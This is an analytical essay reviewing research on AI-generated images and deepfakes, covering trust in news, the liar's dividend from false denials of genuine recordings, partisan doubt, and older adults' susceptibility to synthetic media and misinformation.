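A publisher's advantage depends partly on whether people believe its pictures. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some saw the original news agency photograph and others saw a closely matched AI-generated image. Half of each group also saw a line underneath saying where the picture came from. Participants could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter, before saying whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

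| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The type of picture made no significant difference to demand for the newsletter. The experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than about eight percentage points, but not one of two or three. Without a label, participants couldn't tell the pictures apart, and nearly half thought the real photograph was AI-generated. That share is larger than in most detection tests, perhaps because participants had to answer a yes-or-no question from memory, and the question mentioned only AI. Only about half of those who saw the label believed it.

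People's beliefs about the picture were linked to a much larger difference. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and they rated the site's quality lower, even when the photograph was authentic. If the belief caused the lower demand, a news organisation could lose readers who mistake its real photographs for AI-generated ones.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign this belief. Someone who dislikes the site or found the article dull may be more likely to suspect the picture, and would be less likely to want the newsletter anyway. Participants also answered the question about AI after deciding on the newsletter, so some who had turned it down may have been looking for faults.

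Adena and colleagues also report that AI images raised demand by about ten points among people who misjudged whether the picture was AI-generated, and lowered it by about as much among those who judged correctly. They conclude that AI images help a publisher as long as readers don't notice them. But people who misjudge an AI image think it is real, and people who misjudge a real photograph think it is AI-generated. Both results therefore compare people who believed the picture was real with people who didn't, and have the same weakness as the overall ten-point gap.

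In a better test, the researchers used only the differences in belief caused by randomly assigning pictures and labels. On this evidence, thinking the picture was AI-generated lowered people's opinion of the site, but the estimated effect on newsletter demand was too imprecise to be useful. The method assumes that a label changes opinions of the site only by changing what people think of the picture, which is doubtful. One participant who saw the AI label wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

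### Trust in news since AI images became common

Surveys show low trust in news, but they can't isolate the effect of AI. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories. According to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, 37% trusted the news overall, the lowest figure since the series began in 2015, and trust had fallen in 29 of those countries and territories. The largest falls were in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru.

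Trust in the mass media rose in the United States over the past year. Gallup polls Americans on how much they trust the mass media and counts those who answer "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The 2025 figures below come from Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026).

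| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 28% | 33% |
| Republicans | 8% | 22% |
| Democrats | 51% | 50% |

Republicans account for most of the increase in trust (Saad, 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*, Gallup). Synthetic media did not become rarer in those twelve months, and Republicans did not stop seeing it, so something else must have raised trust. AI may still have had an effect, since trust might have risen further without it.

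Most of the long decline in trust in news also came before AI images were common. Gallup's figure fell from 68% in 1972 to 55% by the late 1990s. Low trust is not limited to news. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that Americans' average confidence in national institutions has been below 30% for five years running.

Measured trust in news could fall because people's idea of news has changed, even if every newspaper kept its readers' trust. In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, social media and video networks overtook both television and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used source of news. Someone who thought of the evening bulletin when asked about "the news" in 2016 may now think of TikTok and report less trust, while trusting the bulletin as much as ever. Jim Egan, the survey report's lead author, says that people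 still largely trust the news providers they know best. To find out whether AI has weakened that trust, researchers would need to ask the same people about the same outlets over several years and know how much synthetic media each person had seen.

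## Dismissing genuine recordings as fake, and disagreement between political groups

A politician caught on video taking a bribe doesn't need voters to lose trust in the news generally. He only needs enough of them to doubt one recording. The term "liar's dividend", for what he gains by falsely calling it fake, comes from the legal scholars Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

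1. People know that convincing fakes exist.
2. They can't check for themselves whether a particular recording is genuine.
3. So when someone in a genuine recording calls it fake, the denial is believable.
4. The denial costs little, so people with something to hide will make it.

The liar's dividend, the benefit liars get from being able to dismiss genuine recordings as fake, grows as the public learns more about deepfakes. Chesney and Citron also expected people to use their new doubts as an excuse to reject evidence they disliked.

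They leave the fourth step mostly implicit. A liar could also forge a video that contradicts a true accusation, but they call this high-risk because someone may expose the forgery. A denial alone gives experts nothing new to examine.

The second step is weakest when many people already have the recording. In 2018 someone altered a picture of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, so that she seemed to be tearing up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Journalists could debunk it quickly, partly because the original was already circulating widely. A genuine recording that had circulated widely would likewise be harder to dismiss as fake than a clip from one hidden phone.

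### How much a denial should be worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the liar's dividend as the probability that a recording is fake even though it has passed whatever check the viewer or platform applies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 damaging recordings of politicians are fake. A detector catches 80% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine recordings, so 20 fakes and 810 genuine recordings pass. Only 2.4% of the recordings that pass are fake, and that is the probability a politician in one of the genuine ones can point to when dismissing it.

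Some cameras could attach a digital signature that forgers can't copy. If 80% of the genuine recordings had one, nobody could plausibly deny that those recordings were real. But only 162 unsigned genuine recordings would then pass the detector, along with the same 20 fakes, so the chance that an unsigned recording that passed was fake would rise to 11%. Signatures would therefore make it easier to dismiss footage from a witness whose phone didn't add one.

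Viewers can also use the accused person's response to judge whether a recording is genuine. Suppose one in ten damaging recordings is fake, and politicians always deny the fake ones but deny the genuine ones only half the time. A denial then raises the chance that the recording is fake from 10% to 18%, while silence shows that it is genuine. If politicians denied every genuine recording too, voters would learn nothing from a denial. In theory, then, the liar's dividend, which is the benefit politicians get from dismissing genuine recordings as fake, should shrink as more of them do it.

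A denial can also be useful when hardly anyone believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander on trial at the International Criminal Court who is shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that someone cloned his voice. Even if the judges reject this claim, it may delay the trial, force an expensive dispute between experts, and give his supporters something to repeat in public.

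### Experiments with false denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) provided the first experimental evidence in *The Liar's Dividend*. They ran five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022 with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real incident in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some participants watched a video of the remark instead.

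In four of the experiments, the researchers compared silence from the politician with an invented statement that the story or video was false. One version of the statement emphasised how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed political opponents.

Both versions of the denial raised support for the politician when the report was written. Averaged across the experiments, the first version raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read the report and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial.

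In the first experiment, neither version had a clear effect against video. When the researchers repeated it in November 2022, emphasising uncertainty again had no clear effect, but blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. They suggest that people had become more familiar with deepfakes (the share who had never heard of them had fallen from 22% to 8%), or that partisan feeling was running high just after the midterm elections. Partisan feeling seems more likely, because greater familiarity should have made emphasising uncertainty raise support too. The two experiments also recruited people through different survey platforms, which may explain part of the change.

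The contrast between text and video is less certain than it looks. It only just reached statistical significance in the first experiment, and with about 400 people in each video group, the researchers could easily have missed an effect half the size of the one for text. The denials also differed, because the politician called the written report false and misleading but claimed the video was a deepfake, which requires people to believe that someone went to the trouble of making one.

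Schiff and colleagues also tested whether denials worked by making people disbelieve the scandal. In three experiments, they found no clear effect on belief. Some people may support a politician who fights back even if they don't believe him. In the fifth experiment, which used only written reports, the researchers asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words. Of those who saw no response, 44% believed he had, compared with 36% of those who saw one denial and 35% of those who saw the other.

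In the remaining experiment, the researchers compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation. The claim of misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations over the apology, and the plain denial raised it by 0.05. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. Politicians may therefore gain mainly from the denial itself and little from the public's awareness of fakes. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials might work better now that people know about fakes, which their experiments can't test.

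Some evidence suggests that politicians risk little by making false denials. In one experiment, a fact-check rejecting the politician's denial removed the support he had gained from it, but left him no worse off than if he had stayed silent. If this holds generally, politicians who lie this way gain support on average, even if fact-checkers sometimes catch them. A politician in office would probably risk more, because reporters could pursue the lie for weeks, whereas these participants saw a single exchange about someone who had already left politics.

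### Denials of genuine video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, thought it premature to conclude that genuine videos are hard to discredit by calling them fake. They noted that participants in the American experiments had found half of the videos somewhat familiar, which could have made those videos harder to discredit.

In an experiment in early 2024, 182 people, mostly students in Germany, watched genuine footage of an American state politician slurring their speech. The politician was either Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, or Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. Participants had to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

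On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.39 after the denial and 2.97 after the apology, and Comey's at 4.07 and 3.01. The effect is about one standard deviation, roughly ten times the advantage that a claim of misinformation had over an apology in the American experiment with text.

| | Schiff and colleagues' video experiments | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
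| Date | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Participants | About 3,400 US adults | 182 people, mostly German students |
| Genuine recording | Offensive or embarrassing remark | Slurred speech |
| Denial compared with | Silence | Apology |
| Outcome | Support for the politician | Perceived leadership ability |
| Effect of denial | None clear, except 0.14 standard deviations for blaming opponents in 2022 | About one standard deviation |

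The two results are compatible because the researchers compared denial with different things. A politician who apologizes for being drunk at work confirms it, so almost any other response might look better. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that only about a sixth of the effect came from people thinking the video was fake.

The German experiment suggests that people can be persuaded to doubt a genuine video. On a scale from 1 ("not technically manipulated") to 7 ("technically manipulated"), suspicion of Phelan's clip averaged 5.21 after the denial and 4.09 after the apology. For Comey's clip, the averages were 4.12 and 3.32. The experiment had no group that saw the clips without a response, so it can't show how much the denial raised suspicion and how much the apology lowered it. Oddly, people were still undecided about Phelan's clip after reading an apology that accepted it as genuine.

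The choice of recording may have helped the liars too. A forger can make someone sound drunk just by slowing down a clip, while inventing an offensive sentence takes more work. The participants were also judging speech in a foreign language by politicians they had never heard of. To find out whether denial now works against video, researchers would need to show three groups the same clip, followed by a denial for one group, an apology for another and no response for the third.

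Neither team found that a false denial lowered trust in the media compared with silence. The German experiment also detected no drop compared with an apology. In the American experiment with apologies, trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, possibly because an apology raises trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

### Denials in public life

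Public figures called genuine recordings fake before deepfakes were common. Schiff and colleagues cite Jim Fouts, an American mayor who in 2017 dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine.

A more recent case began at the start of September 2025, when a video spread of someone dropping a black bag from an upstairs White House window. An official told Time that it showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance". Hours later, Donald Trump called it "probably AI-generated" and said that the windows don't open (Bennett, 2025, *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*). Hany Farid, an expert on synthetic media, told ABC News that he saw no evidence of AI in the video, though the broadcaster had not independently verified the footage.

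The episode illustrates how easily a public figure can claim that a recording is fake, even when his own staff have just contradicted the claim. It is a poor example of a liar escaping blame, because the bag was hardly a scandal and Trump may have believed what he said. Newsday reported that Trump also said, "If something happens that’s really bad, maybe I’ll have to just blame AI."

Ordinary users also make false accusations, even when they have nothing obvious to gain. For *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, John Twomey and his co-authors analysed 1,231 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine. They found 60 that called real media fake and only 11 that correctly identified a deepfake. This doesn't mean that most accusations are false in general, because in early 2022 there were few deepfakes of the war and a vast amount of real footage.

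Many of the accusations concerned a genuine video in which Vladimir Putin's hand seemed to pass through a microphone because of a technical fault. Some users concluded that he was ill or in hiding and that deepfakes were standing in for him. EBU Spotlight's *Trump video glitch triggers deepfake claims and health concerns* describes how a glitch in a video of Trump later set off much the same theory, with users claiming that he had had a stroke. People can make such mistakes without anyone lying to them, but a politician who wants to deny a recording can expect an audience that already looks for glitches.

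### Venezuela and Minneapolis, January 2026

The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 shows how real footage and fakes circulate together. US forces captured him and his wife early that month and flew them to New York to face charges, according to Butler Eagle's *Fake images and videos are proliferating online* (2026). AI-generated images, altered photographs and old videos spread almost immediately, according to NBC News reporting reproduced in Slashdot's *AI Is Intensifying a 'Collapse' of Trust Online, Experts Say*. PolitiFact identified a set of TikTok clips as AI-generated partly because the Venezuelan flags had the wrong number of stars, or stars of the wrong shape.

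Within days, an officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. The shooting was on video, but people also shared a fake image of the scene, probably made by editing the real footage with AI. Others used AI to "remove" the officer's mask. An image generator can't recover a face that the camera never recorded, so the face it produces is fictional and may resemble somebody who wasn't there.

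On 24 January, federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, in the same city. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) compares a frame from a bystander's video with a widely shared AI-enhanced version in which one of the agents has no head.

The people who shared that picture may well have wanted to publicise the killing, but they also gave anyone who wanted to deny it an obvious flaw to point to. An invented event is simple for fact-checkers to debunk, but here they had to explain both that the picture was altered and that the shooting was real.

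The White House also shared an altered image of an arrested Minneapolis protester, with tears added and her skin darkened, according to Poynter (2026). Huamani (2026) reports in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* that officials had already made a habit of posting AI-generated pictures, many of them cartoonish, and that the administration promised more. If people judge recordings by their source, as Rini's critics argue, such posts may make the government's genuine footage easier to dismiss, at least for those who already distrust the government.

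Journalists identified the fakes described here, and genuine footage of both shootings was easy to find, so The Independent's *This video relating to a Minneapolis ICE seizure is an AI Fake* (2026) goes too far when it states that AI content about these events made it impossible to tell what was real. Renee Hobbs, a professor of communication studies, more plausibly warned on NBC News that people who constantly doubt what they see may stop caring whether it is true. This is a prediction, and readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reacted to the AI quiz in the opposite way, by visiting the newspaper more often, though they had a newspaper they trusted to turn to.

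### Whether doubt follows party lines

Quinnipiac University's *Majority of Voters Think Fatal Shooting of Minneapolis Woman by ICE Agent* (2026) found that, days after Good's death, 82% of registered American voters said they had seen a video of the shooting. Republicans considered it justified by 77% to 10%, while Democrats considered it unjustified by 92% to 4%. The parties disagreed even though most voters had seen genuine footage.

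Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what had happened and whether the shooting was justified, but not about whether the video was real. People who agree on everything a video shows can still disagree about when an officer may shoot. A YouGov (2026) survey a few days later found that showing people real videos of the incident slightly narrowed the partisan gaps on both questions, even though fakes of the same event were circulating. The survey may understate the effect of first seeing the footage, since most people had probably seen it already.

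Partisans judge authenticity unevenly. In experiments by Barari and colleagues, people were more likely to doubt a scandal that hurt their own party, whatever the evidence, as Washington University in St. Louis reported. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found a similar pattern outside the United States, in social media comments in Sudan. Many people who rejected a real deepfake did so because they opposed its message rather than because they noticed signs of AI. They could seem good at resisting deepfakes but still believe one whose message they liked. People who comment on political posts probably hold stronger views than those who just scroll past, so the pattern may be weaker among the general public.

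In the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, however, politicians who denied written reports gained support from voters of every kind. Blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the other party. This widened the gap between the parties by about 0.11, although the difference was no longer significant among the more attentive participants. Chesney and Citron's point about selective doubt would not predict the gain among people from the other party.

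Labels can also help people whose politics incline them to believe a fake. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports an experiment with deepfakes of Joe Biden, including one in which he appeared to admit choosing Kamala Harris to win Black votes. Labels worked best for people who disliked him.

### Whether groups have moved further apart

More doubt doesn't necessarily mean more disagreement. Suppose a genuine video shows a mayor taking a bribe, and the town has equal numbers of his supporters and opponents. A scare about deepfakes could affect them in two ways:

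| | Opponents who accept the video | Supporters who accept the video | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scare | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20 points |
| After, if doubt spreads evenly | 60% | 40% | 50% | 20 points |
| After, if only supporters doubt more | 80% | 20% | 50% | 60 points |

In both cases, average belief in the video falls from 70% to 50%, so an experiment that reported only the average could not distinguish them. If doubt spreads evenly, the town has less shared evidence, but its two camps are no further apart. If only the mayor's supporters become more doubtful, most of one camp thinks he is a crook and most of the other thinks someone framed him.

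None of the studies discussed so far has measured whether synthetic media caused political groups to disagree more about facts over time. Ching and colleagues reviewed research on how deepfakes affect individual viewers' beliefs, memories and behaviour, not disagreement between groups. The experiments on denial come closest, but they report a party gap in support for a politician, caused by a single false statement about a written story. The polls on Minneapolis show a large gap between the parties after people had watched real footage, but they can't show how much of that gap, if any, was due to the fakes.

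A direct test would show randomly chosen Democrats and Republicans altered images of an event, then show everyone the genuine video and ask what happened in it. If the altered images widened the gap between the parties' answers, and the wider gap lasted for weeks, that would be evidence of divergence.

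## Older users

Age may divide people over the facts, as political party does. Politicians and journalists often assume that synthetic media fool older people in particular. In May 2026, a pro-Trump group ran an AI-generated advertisement that showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie checking into a hotel with two left-wing Democrats. Massie said its makers were "hoping the older generation won't realize" that it was a lie, according to The Washington Times (2026). That August, *Boomers on Facebook Are Leaving Comments* (Tangermann, 2026) described men flirting with AI-generated women in Facebook videos, though Tangermann partly guessed the men's ages from their appearance.

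Older users' vulnerability to false or synthetic media has five parts: how much of it reaches them, whether they recognise AI-generated media, whether they can tell true claims from false ones, what they share, and whether they hold on to a correction. Suppose a retired teacher sees more false posts than her grandson because of the Facebook groups she belongs to, and shares more of everything because her friends enjoy it. She is worse than he is at spotting AI-generated faces but better at spotting false claims, so neither is more vulnerable in every respect.

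### Sharing false news in 2016

The best-known evidence comes from the 2016 US presidential election. *Less than you think* (Guess, Nagler and Tucker, 2019) matched survey answers to the Facebook posts of 1,191 Americans who gave access to them, and counted links to websites that a journalist had listed as publishers of fake news. People over 65 shared an average of 0.75 articles from these sites, compared with 0.26 in the next-oldest group. After adjusting for ideology, education and the number of links each person posted, the researchers estimated that over-65s shared nearly seven times as many as the youngest adults.

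That famous ratio is very imprecise because young people shared so few of these articles. Based on the standard error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.5 to nearly 30. When the researchers used a different list of websites, the ratio was between three and four. The finding that older people shared more is much better established than the size of the difference.

Most people of every age shared nothing from these sites. NewsLab reports that 11% of over-65s shared a hoax, compared with 3% of people aged 18 to 29. Thirteen of the 1,191 people posted five or more articles each, and together they accounted for roughly half or more of the articles shared.

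Guess and colleagues could see what people posted but not what appeared in their feeds. If an older woman saw five times as many false articles as a younger woman, and each shared 1% of those she saw, the older woman would share five times as many without being more gullible. The researchers also didn't know whether people believed the articles they posted.

### Judging headlines

When researchers ask people to judge whether headlines are true, older people tend to be better at telling true ones from false ones. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) found this in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, which pooled 256,337 judgments by 11,561 participants in 31 American experiments. Older participants were also more inclined to answer "false", but the researchers used signal detection theory to separate this tendency from discernment, so extra suspicion does not explain the result. The researchers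 excluded experiments that measured only sharing.

Sultan says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding How We Interpret and Share Misinformation* that older people may benefit from greater political knowledge and experience. That makes sense for headlines, because someone who has followed politics for fifty years has a good idea of what a pope or a president is likely to do.

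The older people in these experiments may not be typical, however. A 75-year-old who takes online surveys is probably more comfortable with computers than most people that age. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* raises this concern, though it also cites comparisons suggesting that the difference between online and offline samples may be small. The average participant in the pooled experiments was 41, so the result is weak evidence about people in their eighties. Researchers at the University of Florida and the University of Central Florida (2022) compared young adults with older adults of a wide range of ages early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They found that older adults were no more likely than young adults to fall for fake news, except for the "oldest old".

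### Why good judges might share more falsehoods

Guess and colleagues suggested two explanations for the age gap in sharing. One is that people now in their sixties or older never acquired the digital skills needed to judge news online. The other is that memory deteriorates with age, so people forget where they heard a claim but still find it familiar, and familiar claims feel true. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* describes a third possibility, proposed by Brashier and Schacter, that social changes as people age may make them more willing to believe friends and relatives.

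Some evidence supports the explanation based on digital skill. Ben Lyons, a communication researcher at the University of Utah, analysed survey experiments with about 10,000 people and the internet use of about 4,500. He found that digital literacy falls with age but news literacy rises, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?* (2026). An older person may know how newspapers check stories but still not notice that the page they are reading is a paid advertisement.

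Memory is harder to assess from experiments on headlines. People who judge a headline seconds after reading it don't have to remember where they saw it, so older people could do well in such an experiment and still be misled by a rumour they half remember from last month. Lyons also found that older people scored higher on cognitive reflection, the ability to override a tempting wrong answer. But this ability was much more weakly linked to discernment in older people than in younger ones, perhaps because older people rely more on what they already know.

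Ramos and Van Boven (2026), in *The age of misinformation*, tested whether older people are worse at telling true news from false, or more inclined to favour news that helps their own side. Around the 2022 elections in Brazil and the United States, they asked 697 Brazilians and 1,716 Americans how likely they would be to share various political headlines. A follow-up experiment also asked participants whether the claims were true. One false headline said the pope had endorsed Donald Trump, according to CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025).

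Age did not robustly predict how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones, either in what they would share or in what they believed. However, older people were more biased in both towards headlines that favoured their own party. Income, education and measures of how analytically or intuitively people think did not explain this age difference.

Partisan bias of this kind can cause a lot of harm in a feed but be barely detectable in an experiment. For example, a younger and an older voter might be equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, even though the younger voter applies the same standard to both parties and the older one is lenient towards her own party's headlines and strict with the other's.

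| | Younger voter | Older voter |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines believed: own side | 70% | 85% |
| True headlines believed: other side | 70% | 50% |
| False headlines believed: own side | 30% | 50% |
| False headlines believed: other side | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity (d′) on each side's headlines | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| All false headlines believed, if half favour her side | 30% | 32.5% |
| All false headlines believed, if 90% favour her side | 30% | 46.5% |

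The older and younger voters believe almost the same share of false headlines in an experiment that uses equal numbers of headlines from each side. But when nine in ten falsehoods in a feed favour the older voter's party, she believes more than 1.5 times as many of them as the younger voter does.

Lyons (2026), in *Misinformation and the Aging American*, makes a similar argument about the United States. He says most dubious political content online leans right, so older conservatives see many falsehoods that suit their views, whereas experiments usually present a politically balanced set. He adds that older people have smaller, more like-minded networks, so they have more reason to expect approval when they share such content. Together, these conditions could explain why older people do well in experiments but still share dubious content on Facebook.

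Partisanship probably isn't the whole explanation, because Guess and colleagues still found an age gap after adjusting for party and ideology. For partisanship to explain that gap, a 70-year-old who calls himself very conservative would have to act on his ideology more than a 25-year-old who says the same. That is plausible, and Ramos and Van Boven's results point in that direction, but they described their studies as exploratory and measured what people said they would share. The studies also used written headlines, so they didn't test Ramos's claim to The Washington Times that AI makes false stories more vivid and therefore more likely to spread among people whose views they suit.

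### Recognising AI-generated media

Decades of following politics don't help anyone tell whether a stranger's face is real. Older people usually do worse than younger people in tests where they have only the image to go on.

Kim and Kim (2026) report the clearest results in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. They had ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 recreate real portraits, then asked 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 to judge 20 portraits each, half of them real. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later broke down nearly the same data by decade of age in *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. Two other surveys found similar results. Bányász, Gulyas and colleagues (2025) tested Hungarian Facebook users on images in *The resilience of social media users against Generative AI-based visual manipulation*. The CareSide, an Australian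 home care provider for older people, ran a 15-question online quiz on images, video, audio and text.

| | Participants | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1,667 | 88.5% right (20s) | 65.9% right (60s) |
| The CareSide | 3,198 | 79.8% right (18–29) | 65.5% right (65 and over) |
| Bányász and colleagues | 318 | 69.08% right (18–25) | Below 63.57% right (26 and over) |

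The Hungarian survey is weak evidence about old age because its "older" group includes everyone aged 26 and over. It shows that people just out of their teens did better than that group as a whole.

The CareSide's quiz included 1,368 people aged 65 or over, far more than most academic studies, but it is a company's own survey on a subject that concerns its customers. The company shared the quiz online instead of drawing a random sample, and wrote some questions to be hard. Among people aged 18 to 29, those who were "not at all" confident scored 64.8%, compared with 82.4% for those who were extremely confident. People aged 65 or over were less confident on average, and those who did feel confident scored barely higher than those who didn't.

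Kim and Kim's participants also selected themselves, by following social media links to a test that rewarded them with a score and a playful title. However, the gap between participants in their 20s and those in their 60s is so large that self-selection would have to differ greatly by age to explain all of it. Accuracy differed by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among phone users and about 0.2 points among computer users, though very few older participants used a computer. Small screens may hide details that older people need to see, or older people who prefer computers may be more experienced with technology.

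In this test, sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well people told real portraits from AI-generated ones, fell from 2.33 among people in their 20s to 0.87 among those in their 60s. No age group leaned towards answering "real" or "AI", so the older participants did not simply believe everything they saw. On that basis, people in their 60s would have called about a third of the real portraits AI-generated, compared with about an eighth for people in their 20s, and these mistakes matter as much for shared reality as the fakes they missed.

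In *When fakes feel real*, by contrast, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that both younger and older adults rated synthetic faces as more real than real ones, and that the difference was much larger for the older group. They showed real and synthetic faces to 62 people aged 18 to 37 and 94 people aged 60 to 89 in a brain scanner, and analysed the ratings of 147 of them. On a scale from −5 (certainly fake) to +5 (certainly real), the younger and older groups rated real faces almost identically, at 0.18 and 0.17, but the younger group rated synthetic faces 0.43 and the older group rated them 1.28.

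The researchers made the faces with StyleGAN2, an older generator that tends to produce average-looking faces, and removed those with obvious flaws. They suggest that such faces seem familiar and that older people rely more on familiarity. Kim and Kim used newer generators, and participants often said they recognised the images by their texture or painting-like look. Older people might therefore trust a synthetic face that looks ordinary but have no particular preference for one that looks slightly painted. The brain scans do not confirm or rule out this explanation, because the region Washburn and colleagues examined responded to fakes in much the same way in both age groups.

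*Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images*, published in the *Journal of Applied Gerontology* in June 2026, compares how accurately older adults and children recognise AI-generated images. The comparison is useful for deciding whom to protect, but it is a poor way to isolate the effect of old age, because children also differ from 75-year-olds in schooling, knowledge of the world and time spent online.

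### Political deepfakes

The age gap disappears, or even reverses, in some studies of video. In an experiment by Barari and colleagues with invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren, people aged 65 and over were as good as younger people at recognising deepfakes and other fabricated news, according to Washington University in St. Louis. They reacted more strongly to the fakes, however, so the effects on opinion may still differ by age.

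Lewis and colleagues showed people five Tom Cruise videos and warned them that at least one was a deepfake. The share who identified the deepfake was 3.3 percentage points higher for each extra ten years of age. Choosing any other video as well counted as a failure, so older people may have scored better partly because they chose fewer videos.

Evidence that older people are worse at spotting fake videos is also thin. *When fakes feel real* cites an experiment by Doss and colleagues on deepfakes about climate change, in which adults identified 46% of the fakes and students at Carnegie Mellon University identified 80%. But the adults were of all ages, and students at a highly selective university differ from them in much more than age. Washburn and colleagues point out that the video studies reporting no consistent link with age were not designed to look for one, and that some included few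 older people.

Most of these results would make sense if older viewers can judge a political video by its claim, for example by asking whether Warren would really say such a thing. A portrait contains no claim, so only the ability to see small visual flaws helps. Researchers could test this by showing older and younger people the same synthetic face twice, once without context and once making an implausible statement about a subject they know well. If the explanation is right, the age gap should be smaller when the face makes the statement.

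### Birthday wishes for people who don't exist

Much of the AI content that people associate with older Facebook users is not political. Márk Miskolczi of Corvinus University of Budapest studied 146 AI-generated images from 12 public Facebook pages in spring 2025, along with 8,922 comments on them. The pages focused on subjects such as rural life, old age, religion and family. Typical images showed an elderly couple celebrating a long marriage or a child whose birthday everyone had forgotten.

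In *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive*, Setionago (2026) reports that 22% of the comments were birthday wishes, 20% were encouragement and 17% were religious messages. Many commenters wrote as though the people in the pictures were real. Even technically poor images attracted such responses if the story was moving enough. Miskolczi thinks that a long run of friendly comments persuaded later visitors that a picture was genuine.

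Miskolczi rejects the idea that older people are especially susceptible. He told Dolan (2026), in *The psychology behind the deceptive power of AI-generated images on Facebook*, that his findings "do not support this stereotype", because emotion, familiarity and social proof affect people of every age. They probably do, but a researcher can't tell from comments whether they affect every age equally without knowing how old the commenters are. For example, an image of a lonely grandmother may attract older users or younger ones who miss their own grandmothers.

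The comments are also uncertain evidence of what people believed. Miskolczi removed more than 2,000 comments, about a fifth of those he had collected, because they appeared to come from automated accounts, but nobody has independently validated the checklist he used to identify them. Some of the remaining commenters may have been joking, and others may have typed "happy birthday" without considering whether the child was real. Even if someone did believe the child was real, that mistake would damage shared reality much less than a false belief about a war or an election.

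### Health information

Exposure is easier to measure on the open web than in feeds. Lyons and his colleagues recorded the browsing of more than 1,000 American adults for four weeks, collecting about nine million URLs, including 500,000 YouTube videos. They identified 1,055 health websites and judged 78 to have low credibility.

Only 13% of participants visited any of these 78 sites, and their visits made up 3% of all health browsing, according to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*. The busiest 10% of participants made more than three-quarters of the visits, largely because so few people visited at all. Even if those 13% had all visited equally often, the busiest 10% would have made about 77% of the visits.

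Older people look up health information more often, so they would see more bad information even if they chose websites the same way younger people do. But low-credibility sites also made up a larger share of their health browsing. Henry reports in *Older people are more likely to be exposed to online health misinformation* that the same was true on YouTube, where older people watched less overall but a higher proportion of what they watched came from low-credibility sources. Those who read more right-leaning partisan news had the most exposure.

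Social feeds seem to have played little part in this. The researchers looked at which pages people had come from and found few signs that Google or Facebook had sent them to low-credibility sites. People mostly reached those sites directly or from similar ones. Lyons also said that the age difference was much bigger for politics than for health, perhaps because sharing a dubious remedy doesn't make people feel they are supporting a team.

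Most older people in this study visited no low-credibility sites, so the average for the group can mislead. A campaign that warned all older people about online health advice would mainly reach people who didn't need the warning, and might make some of them doubt good advice. The study didn't measure synthetic media, and a low-credibility site may publish true articles.

### Holding on to a correction

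If older people forget the source of a claim more easily than the claim itself, corrections should wear off faster for them. An 80-year-old might accept on Monday that a video of a flooded hospital is fake, but by the following week remember the flood and forget that the video was fake.

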